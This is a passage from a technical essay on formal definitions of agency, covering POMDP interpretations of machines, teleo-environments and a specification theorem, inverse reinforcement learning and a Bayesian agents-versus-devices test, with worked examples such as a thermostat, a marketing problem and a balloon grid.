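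In the Bellman equation, the best action depends on the beliefs that will follow it. If the machine's beliefs changed differently from how the equation assumes, each output could be optimal for the current belief while the whole sequence was a poor plan. The proposition rules this out, so $V^*(\psi(\cdot \mid y))$ is the greatest expected reward available from each state $y$ of the machine, according to the attributed model.

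The proposition does not cover actions that the machine never takes in a given state. The observer still needs a model of those actions, because an action is optimal only in comparison with the alternatives. She can choose any model in which the alternatives are no better than the action taken, and no experiment on the machine will refute it.

### An example from marketing

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem in Sondik's 1978 paper *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* describes it as a marketing problem. The hidden state is whether consumers prefer a company's brand (state 1) or not (state 2). The company can sell a luxury version (action 1) or a standard version (action 2) of its product, and then observes a purchase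 (sensor value 1) or no purchase (sensor value 2).

The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of hidden state 1. The output is 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. When the output is 2, the next state is

$$g(1,m) = \frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5m+60} \qquad \text{or} \qquad g(2,m) = -\frac{1}{5} - \frac{12}{5m-40}$$

depending on whether the input is 1 or 2. From $m = 0.5$, an input of 1 leads to $1.8 - 72/62.5 = 0.648$, and an input of 2 leads to $-0.2 + 12/37.5 = 0.12$.

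These formulas contain no hidden states or probabilities, so it is worth checking them against Bayes' rule. Under action 2, consumers who prefer the brand continue to do so with probability 0.5, and those who do not prefer it come to do so with probability 0.4. Starting from even odds, the probability of hidden state 1 after the transition is therefore $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.45$. A purchase has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives

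$$\Pr(1 \mid \text{purchase}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.45}{0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.55} = \frac{0.405}{0.625} = 0.648$$

$$\Pr(1 \mid \text{no purchase}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.45}{0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.55} = \frac{0.045}{0.375} = 0.12$$

Both results match the machine's, and they do so for any starting belief in this range, because the machine's formula and Bayes' rule both simplify to $(9m+36)/(5m+60)$ after a purchase and to $(m+4)/(40-5m)$ after no purchase.

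The outputs depend on the payoffs:

| | Hidden state 1 | Hidden state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | −3 |

Biehl and Virgo list these numbers as rewards, but action 1 would then be the better choice when $m = 1$, and the machine chooses action 2. The output rule makes sense if the numbers are costs, which fits the 1978 paper's subject, the control of discounted costs, though the marketing story then no longer explains the payoffs. Action 1 has the lower expected cost over the next step alone when $m$ is below 0.2. The machine switches at 0.1188 instead because, with Hansen's probabilities, action 1 also makes the higher-cost hidden state more likely afterwards.

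A discrepancy in the published numbers shows how exacting the second condition is. Hansen gives consumers who prefer the brand a probability of 0.8 of continuing to prefer it under action 1, while Biehl and Virgo give 0.2. The corresponding purchase probabilities differ in the same way. The formulas for the machine's state changes under action 1 agree with Biehl and Virgo's table, so its beliefs are consistent. But solving the problem with that table and Hansen's discount factor of 0.9 gives a switching point of about 0.164, so the machine takes the wrong action at $m = 0.12$. The mistake reduces a total of roughly 18.5 by only about 0.16, but the machine still fails the definition. The discrepancy is probably a copying error. It does not affect the claim that such machines exist, since one can build the machine from Hansen's numbers instead.

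### A thermostat that passes

The simplest thermostat also satisfies the definition. The following construction is only an illustration, but it uses nothing beyond the two conditions.

Suppose the thermostat receives one of two readings, cold or warm, and its internal state stores the latest one. Its mapping is reactive: it heats in the state "cold" and does not heat in the state "warm". The observer attributes to it a model with two hidden states, a cold room and a warm room, and a sensor whose reading always matches the new hidden state. She interprets the internal state "cold" as certainty that the room is cold, and "warm" as certainty that it is warm. The reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm room unheated, and 0 otherwise.

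The beliefs are consistent. If the sensor is perfect, it never reads "cold" in a warm room, so after a "cold" reading Bayes' rule gives probability 1 to a cold room, whatever the previous belief. The thermostat moves to the state "cold", which represents that belief. The outputs are also optimal, since the thermostat earns a reward of 1 at every step and no policy can earn more.

This argument does not depend on what heating does to the room. The observer could attribute to the thermostat the belief that boilers make rooms colder, and it would still count as solving the POMDP, because she rewards it for heating cold rooms, not for making them warm. If she instead rewarded it for every step in which the room is warm and subtracted the cost of fuel, heating a cold room would be optimal only if the attributed model made warmth more likely with heating than without it. Whether the thermostat's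 model of the world can be absurd therefore depends on which goal the observer chooses, and nothing about the thermostat determines that choice.

A thermostat with a gap between its switching temperatures is slightly harder to read as a POMDP solver. Because $\pi^*$ is a function of the belief, two internal states that carry the same belief must produce the same output. At 20 degrees the boiler may be on or off, so the observer cannot read both states simply as certainty that the room is at 20 degrees. She can add the boiler's current setting to the hidden states and assume a small penalty for each switch. Leaving the boiler alone at 20 degrees is then optimal, and the thermostat's one bit of memory can be read as its belief about whether the boiler is on.

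The beliefs attributed to the simplest thermostat change, but they only repeat the latest reading, so "it heats when it believes the room is cold" predicts nothing more than "it heats when the reading is cold". The tiger counter's beliefs are more useful because each summarises many different histories. The definition does not measure this difference, and it cannot by itself separate believers from reactive mappings. In fact, every deterministic machine satisfies the definition for some choice of POMDP. A thermostat is also a regulator, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can give a similar interpretation to any agent that succeeds at a regulation task.

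### What the definition assumes

Someone has to decide what counts as the machine before interpreting it. In a heated house, it could be the metal strip, the strip and the boiler, or the whole house. The strip's input is the temperature of the air around it, whereas the house's inputs include the weather. These machines have different interpretations, and nothing in the definition determines which to choose. Biehl and Virgo say that a procedure for discovering agents on this basis would take a machine as input and search for a POMDP interpretation, ignoring how the machine came about. They contrast this with *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 proposal by Kenton and colleagues that considers the process that created a system.

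The definition is more flexible about detail within the boundary, because several internal states can carry the same belief. An observer can therefore treat the many molecular arrangements of a warm metal strip as a single belief that the room is warm. But the definition requires exact Bayesian updating, which makes this flexibility less useful, since even a rare error caused by thermal noise can rule out an interpretation. Biehl and Virgo leave out approximate inference to keep the concepts simple.

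Exact optimality is probably the least realistic requirement for animals and people. A person who checks the hall once too often before looking in her coat has made a small error of judgement, but it cannot be described as an error under the definition. Either she is not solving the attributed POMDP, or she is solving a different one in which checking the hall again was the right thing to do. So under this definition a system can have false beliefs about the world but can never choose badly given its beliefs, whereas ordinary explanations of behaviour allow both kinds of mistake.

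The rewards are harder to check than the beliefs. A machine that satisfies the definition never observes its reward, which exists only in the interpretation. An experimenter can watch the internal state change with each input and compare the changes with Bayes' rule, but the only evidence about the reward is which action the machine takes. The tiger counter shows that the same actions may fit very different rewards. With hearing that is 85 percent accurate and a penalty of 100 for meeting the tiger, it is optimal to wait for a lead of two. The same rule is also optimal with 65 percent accuracy and a penalty of 20, as long as the discount factor is close to 1. An observer can therefore satisfy both conditions by reading the counter as 97 percent confident and very averse to the tiger, or as 78 percent confident and much less averse.

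An experimenter studying an animal might look for a physical signal of success, such as food, and require the attributed reward to track it. The definition does not require such a signal. Adding this requirement would exclude many artificial readings, but the experimenter would have to decide in advance what the animal wants.

The attributed model may also be false. Suppose someone holds a lit match under the thermostat in a freezing room. On the reading above, the thermostat becomes certain that the room is warm and turns the boiler off, which is rational given that belief. The attributed model treats the sensor as perfect, so the attributed beliefs can never include doubt about it. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the thermostat still counts as a POMDP solver, although its outputs no longer affect anything. Biehl and Virgo keep the earlier scheme's separation of the model from the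 true environment, which lets an observer describe such mistakes. But this separation also means that success or failure in the real environment is no longer evidence for or against the interpretation.

Biehl and Virgo's claim is modest enough that most of these points do not refute it. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as a POMDP solution, so we cannot say whether a thermostat is an agent until someone supplies the interpretation. They do not claim that a system has only one interpretation, or that passing the test shows it has a mind. They present the definition as a step towards a more general one and accept that a POMDP is only one way to express what it means to have a goal.

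### Same behaviour, different internal states

The definition can distinguish systems whose behaviour is identical, a strength that the thermostat example does not show. Hansen's algorithm solves the marketing problem with a controller that has only three internal states. If this controller and a continuous machine built from the same probabilities both start from even odds, they both act optimally and give the same output after every sequence of purchases and non-purchases.

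An observer can read the continuous machine as solving the marketing problem, but not the three-state controller. The controller begins in a state with output 2 and stays there as long as consumers keep buying. Over the same purchases, Bayes' rule moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.648 and then to 0.661, and one state cannot represent all three beliefs. Starting from a belief of 0.663, which further purchases leave unchanged, does not solve the problem, because the controller also returns to this state after a non-purchase followed by a purchase, when the belief should be about 0.61.

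The three-state controller discards any difference between beliefs that never affects its choice of action. The tiger counter happens to pass because each of its five positions corresponds to exactly one belief. So optimal behaviour in a POMDP does not guarantee that a system's internal states carry that POMDP's beliefs, even in the weak sense that an observer could label the states with them. The observer may still find another POMDP that the three-state controller solves.

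Whether this sensitivity to internal states is desirable depends on what the observer wants to explain. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to the same research programme but interprets only externally visible behaviour. It treats the controller and the continuous machine as the same system, so any beliefs attributed to one also belong to the other.

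## Why input-output behaviour fits many beliefs and goals

McGregor and colleagues ask which beliefs and goals fit a given transducer, meaning a complete description of how a system responds to its inputs that leaves out the mechanism behind the responses. The three-state controller and the continuous machine have the same transducer. In general, many combinations of beliefs and goals fit a given transducer, and for any deterministic system, at least one combination makes its behaviour the only right one.

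### Transducers and teleo-environments

A transducer gives the probability of each possible next output. After the system produces an output and receives an input, the transducer becomes another transducer, which describes the system's behaviour from then on. The tiger counter starts as a transducer that listens. After a sound from the left, it becomes a transducer that listens once more and then, if the next sound also comes from the left, opens the right-hand door.

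This definition looks circular because it defines transducers in terms of transducers. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* makes it rigorous with coinduction, a mathematical method for objects that unfold without end. The paper also proves that a transducer is equivalent to an infinite table that gives the probability of every output sequence for each finite input sequence, where no output may depend on later inputs.

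The environment is also a transducer, except that it takes actions and gives sensor values. McGregor and colleagues add a signal that marks each step as a success ($\top$) or not ($\bot$), and call the result a teleo-environment. The system does not receive this signal. Its attributed goal is to make success as likely as possible to occur at least once, so a second success is worth nothing. If $W(\pi, \varepsilon)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ ever succeeds in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, then

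$$W(\pi,\varepsilon) = \Pr(\top) + \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s, a, \bot)\, W(\pi_{s,a},\, \varepsilon_{a,s,\bot})$$

The first term is the chance of success on the current step. The sum covers the cases without success. In it, $\pi_{s,a}$ and $\varepsilon_{a,s,\bot}$ are the policy and environment that remain after sensor value $s$ and action $a$.

The tiger problem fits this form with some changes. Success means opening the door with the reward, and opening the tiger's door destroys every later chance of success. Each turn of listening also has a 5 percent risk of destroying every later chance. Without that risk, the agent could always improve its odds by listening again, and no policy would be best. Waiting for a lead of two is optimal in this version, as in the original problem, and succeeds about 85 percent of the time.

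McGregor and colleagues count a teleo-environment as a permissible attribution if the system's policy is optimal for it. An observer may then say that the system believes its surroundings work as the teleo-environment specifies and wants what the teleo-environment's signal marks as success. As in Biehl and Virgo's scheme, the attribution doesn't depend on the true environment.

Permissibility is a very weak condition. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* defines a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero probability of success. Every policy is therefore optimal, so an observer can describe anything as a rational agent in a hopeless situation.

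### The specification theorem

A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one. The attribution then predicts exactly what the system will do, and the teleo-environment is said to specify the policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that some teleo-environment specifies a given policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, they build an environment that tests for it. As long as the system takes the actions the policy prescribes, the environment gives a random sensor value on each step, with all values equally likely, and success with probability 3/4. After any other action, the environment turns into doom.

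A system that follows the policy has a fresh 3/4 chance of success on every step, so it succeeds eventually with probability 1. Any other policy must depart from it for the first time after some finite history, with some probability $q$. Suppose there are $k$ sensor values and the history is $n$ steps long. The history has probability $(1/4k)^n$ of occurring without a success, and there is a further chance of 1/4 that the step of the departure brings no success either. The other policy therefore fails for good with probability at least

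$$\frac{q}{4}\left(\frac{1}{4k}\right)^{n}$$

This is always above zero, but it can be tiny. For example, the matching-sounds device acts differently from the tiger counter after left, right, right. With $q = 1$, $k = 2$ and $n = 3$, that sequence alone gives the device a 1 in 2,048 chance of failing in the counter's test environment. The counter is certain to succeed there, so it is the better policy.

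The other half of the theorem concerns policies that involve chance. Suppose a modified counter responds to its first sound by opening a door with probability 0.3 and listening with probability 0.7, and is otherwise deterministic. It behaves just like someone who tosses a weighted coin in advance to choose between two deterministic policies. If those policies succeed with probabilities $W_1$ and $W_2$, the mixture succeeds with probability $0.3\,W_1 + 0.7\,W_2$. This average cannot exceed both $W_1$ and $W_2$, so at least one of the deterministic policies does as well as the mixture, and the mixture is not uniquely optimal in any environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows how to split any random policy in a similar way.

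For a teleo-environment to specify a policy, the system's behaviour must keep affecting its chance of success. The modified tiger problem makes the counter optimal but does not specify it, because once a door has opened, success has either happened or become impossible, and any later behaviour is equally good. The environment must also give every sensor value a positive probability as long as the system follows the policy. Otherwise the system could respond to an impossible value in any way without affecting its chances. This requirement prevents an observer from reading a faulty counter as a clock by treating half of its inputs as impossible.

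### A kind of no-go theorem

Every deterministic system's responses are optimal for some task, so an experimenter cannot identify agents by recording a system's responses and checking whether such a task exists. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" because it undermines this test. Even Dennett's lectern passes if the observer counts staying put and moving as its two possible outputs, since staying put is uniquely optimal in an environment where moving forfeits success.

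A ratchet passes the theorem's test, but a cell whose movements are partly random fails it, because no teleo-environment makes random behaviour uniquely optimal among all policies. The theorem therefore separates predictable systems from unpredictable ones, which is not the distinction needed to identify agents.

McGregor and colleagues consider the theorem mathematically unsurprising and compare it with the representation theorems of decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, they match a ranking by expected utility. Such representations are unique up to fairly simple transformations, such as a change in the unit of utility. But the proofs start from the person's preferences, which an observer of behaviour does not know. Inferring preferences from choices requires knowing the chooser's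 beliefs, and vice versa. When both are unknown, the teleo-environments that specify a policy can differ in much more than the unit of utility.

The theorem does not show that all these attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it is rarely if ever useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. Their framework has no way to rank attributions, which they list as a crucial gap.

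### The same trick with a POMDP

A similar construction shows that every deterministic machine satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition for some choice of POMDP. The proof below uses only their two conditions, but it is not theirs.

Take a deterministic Moore machine with internal states $Y$, a finite set of inputs $S$ and at least two possible outputs. It moves from $y$ to $f(y,s)$ on input $s$ and gives the output $\omega(y)$. Let the hidden states of the attributed POMDP be copies of the machine's own states, so that $H = Y$, and let

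$$\kappa(h', s \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} 1/|S| & \text{if } h' = f(h,s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \omega(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the attributed world, inputs are random and the hidden state changes just as the machine's state does. Only the output the machine would give is rewarded. The interpretation map assigns to each internal state $y$ the certain belief that the hidden state is $y$.

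These beliefs are consistent. If the machine is in state $y$ and receives input $s$, the numerator of the consistency equation is $1/|S|$ for $h' = f(y,s)$ and zero for every other hidden state, while the denominator is $1/|S|$. By Bayes' rule, the hidden state is now $f(y,s)$ with probability 1, which is the belief assigned to the machine's new state, $f(y,s)$. Every input has positive probability, so the proof does not rely on the exemption for impossible inputs.

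The outputs are also uniquely optimal. Actions don't change the hidden state, so each one affects only its own reward. The machine outputs $\omega(y)$ at every step and earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Any other output earns nothing now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, which is 1 less. A policy that, with probability $q$, gives a different output after some history of $n$ inputs loses at least $q\,(\gamma/|S|)^n$ in expected reward, because every sequence of inputs has a positive probability.

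On this reading, the tiger counter's beliefs are about a hidden copy of itself, not a tiger. It knows which of five positions the copy occupies, regards the sounds as coin tosses, and wants to open the right-hand door in one position, open the left-hand door in another and listen in the rest. An observer cannot read the three-state controller as solving the marketing problem, but it perfectly solves the problem about its own copy. The construction fails for a machine that changes state at random, because all the states it might enter next would have to carry the same belief, and the construction gives every state a different one.

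So even full knowledge of a machine's internal dynamics does not rule out contrived readings. The copied-state POMDP meets every formal requirement but contains no information about the world outside the machine.

### Acting as if success had not happened

An observer who attributes a teleo-environment to a system also needs to know what to attribute to it one step later. In a POMDP, she would update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the action and the sensor value. McGregor and colleagues find that in a teleo-environment she must also condition on success not having happened yet, even though the system never sees the success signal and may already have succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering.

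Their example has two steps. On the first, the agent either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot sense which one it is in. On the second step, only action A brings success in X and only action B brings success in Y. The agent should take action B, as if it were certainly in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives X a probability of 0.9 and seems to favour A. In X the agent has already succeeded, and another success adds nothing. Taking A therefore gives it a 0.9 probability of succeeding at least once, while taking B guarantees it.

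People reason like this in ordinary situations. Suppose someone emails a job application and receives no confirmation. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the address works and every email to it arrives, and a 10 percent chance that none does. A letter would arrive half the time. A second email is more likely to arrive than a letter, but it would arrive only if the first one had, so the letter is the better choice. It raises the chance that at least one application arrives from 90 to 95 percent.

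In general, if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after a step is optimal for the environment updated by value-laden filtering. The proof is by contradiction. If some other continuation did better in the updated environment, one could follow the original policy, switch to the better continuation only after this history, and raise the overall chance of success. The original policy would then not have been optimal.

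An observer can also avoid value-laden filtering by attributing a different goal to the agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows that any teleo-environment can be rewritten so that success occurs at most once, without changing any policy's chance of succeeding. In the rewritten example, the agent can succeed only in Y, so B is still the best action under ordinary Bayesian updating. One observer can say that the agent is certain it is in Y, while another can say that it gives Y a probability of only 0.1. Both predict the same behaviour, so behaviour does not even determine how confident the agent is or how it updates its beliefs.

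### The absent-minded driver

Real systems have limited memory. Both the specification theorem and value-laden filtering can fail when an observer compares a system only with others that share its limits. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* illustrates this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to turn off at the second. He has no memory, so he cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit.

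A driver who always turns takes the first exit, and one who never turns stays on the motorway, so both miss the second exit. The only alternative for a driver without memory is to continue with some fixed probability $p$ at every exit. He then takes the second exit with probability $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. The only optimal memoryless policy is therefore a random one, tossing a fair coin at each exit.

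The averaging argument does not apply here, because the driver cannot carry out the alternative that would succeed. Tossing a coin once, at the start, and then always turning or always continuing never succeeds. Splitting the coin-tossing policy into alternatives helps only if one of them treats the first exit differently from the second, which takes memory.

Value-laden filtering fails for the same reason. Once the driver has passed the first exit, he should turn at the next one in the updated environment, but he still turns only half the time. A memoryless driver who turned nine times in ten would do better from there. An observer can therefore attribute the original problem to him at the start, but not the updated problem after he passes the exit. The proof that filtering works assumes that the agent can switch to a better continuation after one particular history, and a driver without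 memory cannot recognise that history.

This failure does not require randomness. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* also describes a task in which a system must first take a special starting action and then keep repeating its latest sensor value. With one memory state for each sensor value, the system can copy perfectly but has no state left for the starting action. The best policy within this limit is deterministic and gives up copying one value to make room for the starting action, so after the first step it is no longer the best policy available.

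These cases matter for living things because randomness that looks like a failure to optimise may be the best that a system with little memory can do. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may also help distinguish useful attributions from contrived ones. But an observer then has to know the system's limits, which its policy alone does not reveal. For example, a driver who tosses a coin at every exit might have an excellent memory and not care whether they turn off.

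### When the environment is known

Engineers have studied a more constrained version of the problem since the late 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They assume they know how the environment works and try to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal when the agent sees the state of the world directly.

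Let $R$ list the reward for being in each state, let $P_\pi$ contain the transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and let $P_a$ contain those for taking action $a$ everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

in every state. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. The condition therefore requires the agent's own action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives it from the Bellman equation.

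Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen. Signal 1 sends it to the other room and signal 2 keeps it where it is, and each works 90 percent of the time. The robot sends signal 1 in the hall and signal 2 in the kitchen. Ng and Russell's condition reduces to $R(\text{kitchen}) \geq R(\text{hall})$, so the kitchen may be worth 1 more than the hall, 1,000 more, or the same.

Martin's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists three general sources of this ambiguity. A constant reward makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. The third source, shaping, assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum, each $\Phi$ after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains.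 Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal, even though the rewards for individual moves may be completely different.

If the observer knows the robot's beliefs, the robot's behaviour shows that the hall is not worth more to it than the kitchen. But the observer could instead suppose that the robot has the two signals the wrong way round, so that it expects signal 1 to keep it in the hall and signal 2 to take it back there from the kitchen. Its policy is then optimal only if $R(\text{hall}) \geq R(\text{kitchen})$. On this reading, the robot wants to be in the hall but usually isn't. McGregor and colleagues note that a few later methods, including one that Choi and Kim published in 2011 for partially observable environments, need less knowledge of the environment. They know of none that tries to infer beliefs and goals together from a policy alone,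 and they expect this to take too much computation.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually also assumes that the agent is rational, or irrational in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, meaning any procedure that turns rewards into actions. A planner that maximises $R$ and one that minimises $-R$ yield the same policy, so the robot could want to be in the kitchen and act competently, or want to avoid the kitchen and systematically act against that goal. Testing the robot in more buildings would not distinguish these interpretations, because they predict the same behaviour in every building.

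Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A program that computes a reward function and a planner also computes the resulting policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A pair that rewards the agent for doing whatever the policy prescribes needs only the policy's program and a short addition, which makes it about as simple as any explanation can be. The true account of a person's values and mistakes may well be longer. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about values or rationality that observation cannot supply. This problem is more serious than the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, because the best way to help the agent under one reward function can be the opposite of the best way under another.

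### Three premises behind the argument

Together these results support an argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal a model of the world. For any deterministic system there is a test environment, unrelated to its real surroundings, in which its policy is uniquely optimal. Someone who knows only the policy has no grounds for rejecting this attribution, and so cannot conclude that the system has a model of its real surroundings. The argument has three premises:

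- The observer is free to choose both the environment and the goal.
- A contrived attribution costs nothing, so it is as good as a natural one.
- The observer knows only one policy and does not see how it would change if the goal changed.

Fixing the environment is not enough to infer a system's model of the world from its behaviour if the goal may still be anything. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning do not let the observer choose the environment freely, and neither do supporters of the free energy principle, who derive a system's beliefs from its actual surroundings. But suppose an observer must credit the tiger counter with a correct model of the tiger and the sounds. She can still make the reward depend on the sequence of sounds so far and give it only for the move the counter makes. The counter is then optimal in the true environment, but the tiger's location is irrelevant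 to what it should do, so its behaviour is no evidence that it models the tiger. To learn anything about hearing or tigers from the counter's policy, she also has to restrict the goal, for example to the payoffs behind the two doors.

Dennett objects to contrived attributions because he thinks an attribution has to add predictive power. The test environment adds none, since an observer must already know the whole policy to construct it. Orseau, McGill and Legg turn a similar objection into a statistical comparison in their 2018 proposal for telling agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues also regard contrived attributions as unhelpful, and their theorem shows only that optimality cannot be what makes an attribution good. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that simplicity alone is not enough either, at least when the observer must also infer how rational the system is.

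In 2025, Richens and colleagues published a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. They do not limit the agent to a single policy, and they hold the environment fixed and specify the goals in advance. The copied-state reading assigns reward to one particular output in each state, so it does not show what the machine would do if it had to achieve something else.

Another response is to look inside the system instead of relying on behaviour. Checking only whether the internal states support a consistent reading does not help, because the copied-state POMDP passes that check for every deterministic machine. The observer would have to change those states and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly, as it does in the Bayesian program.

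## Choosing between an agent description and a device description

An observer can describe any deterministic system as pursuing some contrived goal, but must already know what the system will do to state that goal. "The mouse wants the cheese" is more useful, because a few words predict many movements. An observer could therefore prefer whichever description predicts more behaviour with less complexity. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this preference into a way to calculate, from a single trajectory, the probability that a system is an agent.

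"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" calls a system a device when an observer describes its mapping from inputs to outputs directly, and an agent when she describes it by the goal it pursues. Every system can be described both ways, so the paper's calculation measures how much sense each description makes to a particular observer.

### Prediction and description length

Suppose a woman walks through a city and passes 20 junctions, with four possible directions at each. Listing her choices takes 2 bits per junction, or 40 bits. If she is heading for one of 1,000 places and always takes the shortest route, which is unique, naming the place takes about 10 bits and predicts the same 20 choices. By a common convention, each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, so the description that names her destination is about $2^{30}$ (a billion) times as probable as the list.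 If she had turned left at every junction, "always turn left" would probably have been the shortest description.

Most descriptions also make some wrong predictions. If a description is $\ell$ bits long and gives the observed behaviour a probability of $P$, its weight is $2^{-\ell}P$, which corresponds to a total length of $\ell + \log_2(1/P)$ bits. Describing the walker by a goal, even one it pursues clumsily, can therefore take fewer bits in total than a long list.

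Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The game player is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network maps each board position to a move and plays well even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numerical weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The agent description is therefore clearly preferable, even though the network is a reactive mapping.

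In the formal version, the observer gives each device $d$ a prior weight $w_d$ and each goal $u$ a prior weight $w_u$. Let $d(y \mid x)$ be the probability that device $d$ produces the observed outputs $y$ in response to the inputs $x$, and let $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for an agent with goal $u$. The observer adds these up:

$$M_d = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

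If she starts with even odds between devices and agents, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

### Four balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). An experimenter steers a yellow triangle through the grid one cell at a time. Each balloon is a possible goal with a prior weight of 1/4. Orseau and colleagues found the best moves for each goal by solving a decision problem in which the agent sees its position and earns a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon.

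A device's move depends on its context, which is the kind of cell ahead (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and the device's last move. That makes 24 contexts. With four possible moves in each, there are $4^{24}$ deterministic devices, on the order of $10^{14}$. They are almost reactive mappings, since they remember only one move.

Both kinds of description allow for mistakes. An agent makes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$, and the observer averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. If only one move is best at each of $T$ steps, and the triangle makes that move $T^+$ times, the average is

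$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-T^+}$$

For devices, the observer averages over every way of dividing the probability among the four moves in each context $c$. If the triangle was in context $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and made move $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, the result is

$$M_d = \prod_{c} \frac{3!\,\prod_{i} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

Suppose the triangle takes five steps, each the only best move towards the same balloon. The agent formula gives 1/6 for that goal. Multiplying by the prior weight of 1/4 gives 1/24. The other three goals can only add to this, so $M_g$ is at least 1/24.

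The device formula depends on the route. If the triangle is already facing the balloon and crosses open floor in a straight line, all five steps share one context. Then $M_d = 3!\,5!/8! = 1/56$, and the probability of agency is at least

$$\frac{1/24}{1/24 + 1/56} = 0.70$$

If the route winds between walls so that every step occurs in a new context, $M_d = (1/4)^5 = 1/1024$, so the probability of agency is at least 0.97.

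The difference comes from how each description learns. In a new context, the device description gives every move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, and the five numbers multiply to 1/56. But what the device description learns in one context doesn't help in the next. The agent description only has to learn how reliably the triangle makes good moves, and this carries over to every context. If the triangle makes the best move five times in a row, the agent description gives those moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6.

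The formulas can also misclassify a simple device as an agent. If a puck slides ten cells across open floor towards a balloon further along the same row, its device likelihood is 1/286 and its agent likelihood is at least 1/44, so the probability that it is an agent is at least 0.86. "Keep going" is a very simple rule, but the device prior does not treat it as simpler than any other pattern of moves. An observer with a better device prior would probably classify the puck correctly.

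### The trajectories

The table gives the results as negative natural logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so the better description has the lower number. A difference of $x$ means odds of $e^x$ to one in favour of that description.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
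| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changes target on the way, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changes target on the way, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

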